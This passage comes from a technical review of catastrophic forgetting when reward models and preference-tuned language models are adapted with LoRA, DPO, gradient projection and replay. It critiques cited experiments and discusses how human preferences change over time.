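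As a control, the researchers shrank a neighbouring direction that came from the original matrix, which made forgetting worse. This shows that shrinking a strong direction doesn't necessarily reduce forgetting. But it doesn't show that intruders are worse than the rest of the adapter's update, because the control damaged the original weights. A better control would shrink the whole adapter until it lost the same amount of new-task accuracy, then compare the forgetting.

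The method needs no old data, so an engineer could try it on an adapted reward model, though nobody appears to have done so. It would not detect changes in the scoring layer. That layer has only one output direction, so the count could be zero even if training had reversed every preference.

### Small α at high rank

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa with α = 2r in their main experiments and with α = 8 at every rank in a second set. Accuracy on the new tasks was similar in both. At rank 64, for example, accuracy on the entailment task was 87.2% with α = 2r and 86.7% with α = 8. But high-rank adapters had more intruders and showed more forgetting with α = 8. Their loss on the original kind of text was higher, and when the model learned six tasks in turn, accuracy on the earlier ones fell further.

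The updates also differed in effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions each one used. For adapters of rank 768, the effective rank was above 100 with α = 2r but stayed below 50 with α = 8, so the adapters with the smaller α used little of their capacity.

Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that α = 2r is the better choice, particularly at high rank. But α itself may not have made the difference, because they don't report retuning the learning rate for each value of α. With α = 2r, they kept the product of α and the learning rate at 0.0024, but they give no learning rate for α = 8. If they kept the same product there, the settings at rank 64 were as follows:

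| Quantity at rank 64 | α = 2r | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| α | 128 | 8 |
| Effective scale | 2 | 0.125 |
| Learning rate | 0.000019 | 0.0003 |
| Signal, relative to α = 2r | 1 | 1 |
| Drift, relative to α = 2r | 1 | 16 |

The adapter with the smaller α would then have trained at a learning rate 16 times higher. The researchers' sweep showed that higher learning rates cause more intruders and more forgetting, so the higher rate alone could explain the result. It would also explain how the adapter reached similar accuracy despite its much smaller scale.

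A higher learning rate could also explain the low effective rank, because it moves A further from its random start, and A's rows may turn towards the same few useful directions. In a related test, Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A and trained only B, which sharply reduced the number of intruder dimensions. They didn't report whether forgetting also fell.

The two sets of runs may also differ in other ways. Full fine-tuning has no α, so its results should be about the same in both sets. Yet its accuracy on the entailment task was 86.2% in the α = 8 set and 87.5% in the other, and its accuracy on a common-sense task differed by 3.3 points. Chance or a change in the training procedure could explain these differences.

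Learning rates complicate their findings on rank too. The main experiments kept the product of α and the learning rate constant, so the rank-1 adapter's learning rate was 64 times the rank-64 adapter's. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, it would be only 8 times as high. Low-rank adapters had more intruders and forgot the most when the model learned six tasks in turn, but their higher learning rates may be part of the reason. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues trained a vision transformer with a single learning rate and found instead that high-rank adapters forgot more.

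### Comparison with the robot result

In the Cheetah robot experiment, a larger adapter weight gave more of the new style and less of the original reward. In the RoBERTa experiment, the larger α was associated with less forgetting. These results don't conflict, because the experiments varied different things.

| | Cheetah reward model | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Effective scale | 0 to 1 at rank 16 | 0.125 or 2 at rank 64 |
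| Learning rate | Apparently the same at every weight | Probably higher at the smaller scale |
| Fit to new data | Better at larger weights | About equal |
| Measure of retention | Return on the original task | Loss on original text, accuracy on earlier tasks |
| Network | Three hidden layers of 256 units | Language model with layers 768 units wide |

The studies differ most in how well their models fit the new data. Marta and colleagues compared adapters that had learned different amounts, and the ones that learned more also forgot more, as in most fine-tuning experiments. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared adapters that had learned about equally well in different ways. The results are compatible if forgetting grows with the amount of learning but, for the same amount of learning, a large α with a low learning rate causes less forgetting than a small α with a high one.

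FLoRA's training may also have been too short for the optimiser to make up for a small weight, whereas RoBERTa was trained for up to five passes over much larger datasets.

The measures differ too. A language model's loss on ordinary text covers a vast range of inputs, and an intruder dimension can disturb many of them at once, whereas the original Cheetah reward concerns only how fast one robot runs. The researchers also retrained RoBERTa's output layer for each earlier task before testing it, so the test measured what the model's internal representation had kept. Someone without the old preference data couldn't repair a reward model this way.

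Intruder dimensions may be less of a problem for reward models because they are often trained on small datasets. In RoBERTa at rank 8, training on less data produced fewer intruder dimensions. But that experiment used far more examples than the 20 or 50 comparisons in the Cheetah task, and repeated passes over a tiny dataset could have a different effect.

To distinguish between these explanations, one could train adapters on one reward model at several values of α, tune the learning rate for each, and stop every run at the same accuracy and average margin on held-out new pairs. If adapters with a large α then ranked more of the old pairs correctly, α would help retention beyond its effect on learning. If all the adapters did equally well, the trade-off on Cheetah would mostly reflect how much each adapter had learned.

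## Sequential training experiments: one preference objective after another

Researchers have trained language and image models on one preference objective, then on another, and retested them on the first. Retention varied widely even when rank and α stayed the same, and much of the variation seems to come from how the two objectives are related.

### One adapter, two objectives

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs to train a language model without a separate reward model. They took two objectives from each of four datasets:

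- **HH-RLHF:** harmlessness and helpfulness, with up to 9,000 training pairs each. The two sets shared less than 1% of their prompts, and no pair had opposite labels in the two sets.
- **HelpSteer2:** verbosity, where the more detailed response wins, and coherence, with about 2,000 pairs each.
- **PKU-SafeRLHF:** harmlessness and helpfulness again, with up to 9,000 pairs each. Many harmlessness pairs set a refusal against a clearly unsafe response.
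- **UltraFeedback:** instruction following and honesty, with 7,000 pairs each.

Every run used one adapter with rank 32 and α = 128, an effective scale of 4. The adapter trained for one pass on the first objective's pairs and then for one pass on the second's. Each dataset had one run in each order, for eight runs in total. The settings list a single random seed.

### Why DPO is an indirect test

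DPO treats the language model itself as a reward model. The implicit reward of a response y to a prompt x is

β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the response's probability under the trained model, π_ref is its probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant, here 0.3. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on these rewards.

The implicit reward depends on the model's prediction for every token of the response. A separate reward model usually computes its score by applying one row of weights at the last token, so the same change to the earlier layers could affect the two rewards differently.

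A second round of training also affects them differently. Bhandari and colleagues followed common practice and began the second stage by resetting the reference to the model from the first. Every margin in the loss then restarts at zero, regardless of what the model has already learned about the pair.

The slope of the DPO loss therefore starts at 0.5 on every new pair. A separate reward model would start with a slope of 0.88 on a pair with a margin of −2, where the new label contradicts its old preferences, and only 0.12 on a pair with a margin of +2. The reward model might therefore forget more than a DPO model when many new labels contradict the old ones.

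Bhandari and colleagues always used the original chat model as the reference for evaluation, so an untrained model has a margin of 0 on every pair and an accuracy of 50%. Accuracy above 50% means that training shifted the model towards the preferred response in more pairs than it shifted it away, although the model may still assign higher probability to the rejected response in many pairs.

### Which old objectives survived

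On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training cut the average helpfulness margin from 0.731 to 0.228 and helpfulness accuracy from 66.1% to 55.4%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness accuracy was 95.9% after helpfulness training. The table shows all eight runs. Its last column gives the change in margin on the same pairs from the old objective when the model trained on the new objective first, without having learned the old one.

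| Dataset | Order | Accuracy on old objective | Change in old margin | Change without earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 67.0% → 61.4% | −0.22 | −0.36 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 66.1% → 55.4% | −0.50 | −0.51 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% → 80.1% | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% → 57.0% | −0.21 | −0.01 |
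| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 95.6% → 95.9% | +2.86 | +1.32 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 67.3% → 57.4% | +0.61 | +0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions, then honesty | 85.1% → 87.8% | +6.92 | +6.15 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instructions | 82.4% → 84.1% | +7.78 | +7.47 |

Bhandari and colleagues attribute the survival of the harmlessness preference on PKU-SafeRLHF to its strong training signal. Its margin after the first stage was 14.07, compared with 0.93 on HH-RLHF. The last column suggests another reason, which is that the new helpfulness labels on PKU-SafeRLHF supported the old preference. Helpfulness training alone raised harmlessness accuracy from 50% to 73.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF but lowered it to 41.1% on HH-RLHF.

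The last two columns have the same sign in all eight runs. Accuracy follows a similar pattern. In the three runs where the model retained the old objective, training on the new objective alone had raised accuracy on the old pairs by at least 23 points. In the other five, it had changed that accuracy by between −12 and +1 points.

Before adapting a model, an engineer could use this as a test that takes little compute, training a temporary adapter on only the new pairs to see whether the new preferences help or harm the old ones. Eight runs on one language model can't establish how reliable the test is. Part of the match also comes from DPO, because the second stage starts from zero margins and the final margin is therefore the sum of the changes in the two stages.

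On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training nearly doubled the average helpfulness margin but cut helpfulness accuracy by 9.9 points. Large gains on some pairs can raise the average margin even when the margins on many other pairs fall below zero, so retention studies should report both measures.

The old objective also affected how well the model learned the new one. Helpfulness on HH-RLHF reached 66.1% when it came first but only 57.8% after harmlessness.

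All eight runs used the same rank, α and learning rate, so those settings can't explain why the models retained some old objectives but not others. The study also can't show whether a lower rank or a smaller α would have preserved helpfulness on HH-RLHF, because it didn't test other values. The amount of training varied by dataset, from about 60 steps on HelpSteer2 to 281 on HH-RLHF and 875 on UltraFeedback, so comparisons between datasets are less certain than comparisons between training orders.

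### Changes in individual pairs

The averages hide changes in both directions among individual pairs. For each old pair, Bhandari and colleagues measured the margin between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, before and after the second stage. Harmlessness training on HH-RLHF lowered the average margin but raised it in 39.3% of helpfulness pairs. On UltraFeedback, about a fifth of old pairs did not improve, despite the overall gains.

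They also sorted the pairs into four groups by their margin after the first stage. For helpfulness on HH-RLHF, the group with the largest margins lost the most (0.093) and the group with the smallest didn't change. On UltraFeedback, the group with the largest margins gained the most, by 0.81 in one order and 1.03 in the other.

A uniform change in margins could produce much the same patterns that Bhandari and colleagues interpret as selective effects of later training. If training shrank or stretched every margin by 10%, the largest margins would change the most. Losses among large margins are also the least likely to change a pair's order.

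Coherence training lowered verbosity accuracy by 6 points, but the margin per token rose in 60.9% of verbosity pairs. The preferred responses in this set are probably longer, and a total over all tokens gives length more weight than an average does. A separate reward model avoids this ambiguity because it gives each response a single score.

### Gradients at right angles

Bhandari and colleagues tested whether forgetting occurs because the new objective's gradient opposes the old one's. At several points in the second stage, they calculated both gradients over the adapter's weights, using a fixed batch of old pairs for the old objective. The average angle between the two gradients was 88.4° to 90.4° in every run. They conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause of forgetting, though they call the evidence only suggestive.

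Outcomes ranged from a loss of 10.7 points to a gain of 2.7, even though the angles were similar. This counts against Steele's proposal that the angle between tasks governs forgetting, but only indirectly, because Steele compares the subspaces that many gradients span, while Bhandari and colleagues compare single gradients.

The cosine between gradients may also be too insensitive to detect even strong conflict between objectives, since it missed strong agreement on UltraFeedback. Training on instruction following alone raised honesty accuracy to 84.3%, so the two objectives push the model in compatible directions. Yet the cosine between their gradients was only 0.004 in one training order and −0.001 in the other.

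Noise between batches may explain why no measured cosine between the objectives' gradients is below −0.007. If the noise in each gradient were ten times as large in norm as the part shared by all batches for that objective, a true cosine of −0.7 would be measured as about −0.007. The cosine between two batches from the same objective would show how much noise shrinks the measured values.

Bhandari and colleagues also found that the adapter's movement in the second stage was perpendicular to the first-stage adapter, but this is weak evidence. They report a length of about 49 for the first-stage adapter, and A's random starting values alone would have a length of 48.9 under the default settings of their software library. If they kept those defaults, they mostly compared the second stage's movement with random numbers, so a right angle was almost inevitable. Subtracting the starting values from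 the first-stage adapter would make the comparison fairer.

How far the adapter moved didn't predict forgetting either. It moved farthest on UltraFeedback, by 16% of its length, but old accuracy rose. It moved least on HelpSteer2, by about 5%, and old accuracy fell by 6 and 9 points. Distance mostly tracked the amount of training. UltraFeedback had 3.1 times as many steps as HH-RLHF, and its adapters moved 1.8 times as far, which is the square root of 3.1.

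### A separate reward model retrained on new topics

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) provide a more direct test in *CPPO* because they retrained a separate reward model. The 1.3-billion-parameter model first learned from 52,243 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts about relationships. It then learned from 40,291 comparisons of summaries on other topics, such as books, travel and cooking, without access to the first set.

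| Reward model | Accuracy on relationships | Accuracy on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 74.4% | not reported |
| After the second round, ordinary training | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| After the second round, with regularisation | 72.0% | 74.8% |

Ordinary training lowered accuracy on the old topic by 4.7 points. The task in both rounds was to choose the better summary, so the model forgot even though only the subject matter changed. The test sets contain about 45,000 and 38,000 pairs, so the standard error from sampling pairs is roughly 0.2 points. Results could vary by more than that between training runs.

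The regularisation method, memory aware synapses (MAS), estimates how sensitive the model's output is to each weight and penalises changes to the most sensitive ones. It halved the loss to 2.4 points and barely reduced performance on the new topics. An engineer can calculate the sensitivities before deleting the old data. A robot manufacturer, for example, could supply a reward model along with its sensitivities without disclosing earlier customers' comparisons.

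### Projecting out the conflict

An engineer who still has the old pairs can use them to correct each update. *HPSv3++* (2026) does this for an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scores generated images. The model had already learned from HPDv3, a set of preferences about images from earlier generators. It then learned from 191,466 pairs of images from a newer generator, with separate labels for appearance and for how well the image matched its prompt. Training changed all the model's weights, with no adapter, and each step worked as follows:

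1. Calculate the gradient g_new on a batch of new pairs.
2. Calculate the gradient g_old on a batch of old pairs.
3. If the inner product g_new · g_old is positive, use g_new unchanged.
4. Otherwise, remove the part of g_new that opposes g_old:

g = g_new − (g_new · g_old / ‖g_old‖²) g_old

The two-input example from the theory section shows the effect of projection. The new pair pushes the reward's weights along (−0.2, 1), and the old pair pushes them along (1, −0.5). These directions conflict because their inner product is negative (−0.7). Projection changes the new direction to (0.36, 0.72), a multiple of (0.5, 1), the direction that left the old margin unchanged. The new margin still grows, at 62% of its original rate. If the new label directly contradicted the old one, projection would remove the whole gradient and the model would keep its old preference.

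This protection is approximate because it holds only for small steps and covers only the average loss on one batch of old pairs. The model can still get worse on other old pairs. *HPSv3++* also uses the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each weight's step after the projection, so the final update may no longer be perpendicular to g_old.

| Accuracy on | Before | After training with projection | After a further stage |
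|---|---|---|---|
| Old preferences | 77.6% | 76.5% | 86.7% |
| New preferences, appearance | 67.2% | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| New preferences, match to prompt | 67.4% | 79.8% | 88.1% |

The model learned a great deal and lost only 1.1 points on the old preferences. But every ablation in *HPSv3++* starts from the model trained with projection. No run repeats that training without projection, so we don't know how much loss the projection prevented.

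Other features of the training could explain the good retention. The learning rate was 0.0000005, a twentieth of the best rate for full fine-tuning in Google's harmlessness experiments, and training made only one pass over the new data. A filter had also removed human labels when both the old reward model and a second automatic judge disagreed with them, so some of the labels that conflicted most with the old preferences were not used in training.

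Projection may also have removed little from the gradient. If the old and new gradients were as close to perpendicular as those Bhandari and colleagues measured, the removed part would be less than 1% of the gradient's length.

The further stage raised accuracy on the old preferences by 10.2 points, although all its human labels came from the new appearance data. It also trained the model to rank images from different generators against each other. This training could explain much of the gain if many of the old test pairs compare images from different generators.

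### Replay and memory consolidation

Projection can also be applied to an adapter after it has been trained. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a three-part method to train the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six preference tasks in turn, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness.

The first is replay, which mixes stored pairs from earlier tasks into the new training data. The co-training baseline in the robot experiments was similar, and it retained less than FLoRA did.

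The second part changes the loss for a margin m from −log σ(m) to

−(1 − σ(m))² log σ(m)

At a margin of 2, this reduces the slope from 0.12 to 0.005, so training almost stops raising the margins of pairs that the model already ranks correctly. At −2, the slope rises from 0.88 to 1.08. However, mistaken labels also gain influence. If the model has learned a preference to a margin of 2, a label that wrongly contradicts it has a slope about 220 times that of a correct one, compared with 7 times under the ordinary loss. This could be a serious problem for robot preferences if 10% of the labels are wrong.

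The third part, memory consolidation, edits the adapter's update after each task, before merging it into the model. It uses singular value decomposition to discard the weakest directions, keeping 90% of the sum of squared singular values. It then halves the part of the update that lies along updates from earlier tasks.

Discarding directions after training lowers the rank of the update but shortens it by at most about 5%. Li and colleagues found that keeping 90% worked better than keeping more or less. This is limited evidence that an adapter doesn't need all the rank it uses. They tested the method on generated text, not on the ranking of old pairs.

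Halving the overlap is harder to justify, because overlapping updates don't always conflict. If a new update repeated an old one exactly, consolidation would halve a change that both tasks needed. Orthogonal gradient projection avoids this by checking the sign of the inner product first.

Li and colleagues compared their method with several others. The table gives the responses' scores out of 100 from a language model judge. The third column shows the average change on the first five tasks from the end of training on each task to the end of the sequence.

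| Method | What it does | Change on earlier tasks | Final average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing to prevent forgetting | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to important weights | −11.8 | 46.2 |
| GEM | Projects gradients, using stored examples | −10.5 | 45.2 |
| O-LoRA | Keeps each new adapter perpendicular to earlier ones | −18.3 | 48.7 |
| Replay | Mixes old pairs into the new data | −6.7 | 49.1 |
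| LifeAlign | Replay, modified loss and consolidation | +1.3 | 57.4 |

LifeAlign's final score was about the same as the 57.0 the model reached when trained on all six tasks together. The change in score on earlier tasks can be misleading on its own. O-LoRA lost the most on earlier tasks but finished almost level with replay because it had learned more initially. L2P, which learns prompts for a frozen model, improved by 3.3 points on earlier tasks but had the lowest final score, 34.0.

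GEM is the method most similar to the projection in *HPSv3++*, and it lost slightly more on earlier tasks than ordinary training did. This adds to the doubt about how much projection contributed to the results in *HPSv3++*. EWC's poor result may come from its settings, since Li and colleagues took the baselines' settings from earlier papers or common practice. Like EWC, MAS and LaLoRA penalise changes to important weights, and both clearly reduced forgetting.

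An ablation suggests that consolidation contributed the most. With neither the modified loss nor consolidation, the model dropped 7.0 points on earlier tasks and finished at 49.1. These figures are close to those for replay, so this version probably still used replay. Adding only the modified loss reduced the drop to 4.5 points, while adding only consolidation reduced it to almost zero.

LifeAlign beat replay by 8.3 points on Qwen, 3.5 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.7 on Mistral 7B. Replay is much simpler, so it is a sensible first choice when the old preference pairs are available. If the old and new preferences never have to apply at once, keeping a separate adapter for each avoids forgetting altogether.

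### When people change their minds

These remedies all treat the loss of an old preference as damage, even though the person who supplied the old labels might no longer agree with them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people stop agreeing with their earlier choices. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed responses from 404 participants who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the cases came up twice in every session.

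On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were least consistent on cases that required more trade-offs, such as when one patient had more dependants but fewer years to gain. If the departures were random, two answers to the least stable case could disagree up to 32% of the time. A new label can therefore contradict an old one even if the person's values haven't changed.

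Inconsistent people were also harder to model. Keswani and colleagues trained a small Bradley–Terry reward model for each participant. Error rates were 16 points higher for participants whose answers and decision rules were both unstable than for those whose answers and decision rules were both stable. In the unstable group, error tended to rise with the number of questions since training.

Many participants relied on fewer factors in later sessions. They might have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they might have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers can't tell these explanations apart from choices alone and should also ask people for their reasons.

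Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, assume that recent preferences are the ones that matter. They let the reward in the Bradley–Terry model change over time and multiply each pair's loss by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is the time of the label, T is the present and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a pair ten time steps older than the newest has a weight of 0.35, and one thirty steps older has a weight of 0.04. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes co-training on all the data. As it approaches 0, only the newest pairs count.

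In simulations where the labels changed over time, Son and colleagues report that their DPO version of this method clearly outperformed methods that ignore time. It also matched ordinary DPO when preferences stayed the same. Their aim is to fit current preferences, so forgetting outdated ones counts as success.

Discounting comparisons by age reduces the weight of preferences that still hold as well as outdated ones. For example, a robot's owner may have changed their mind about speed but still want the drawer closed. If the recent comparisons are only about speed, the old comparisons about closing the drawer lose weight as fast as the old ones about speed.

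Asking the owner to relabel a sample of old pairs would help separate the two. Repeating some of those pairs within the session, as Keswani and colleagues did, would show how much of the disagreement is noise. The engineer could then measure retention on the pairs the owner labeled the same way as before, and treat consistent reversals as new preferences for the model to learn.
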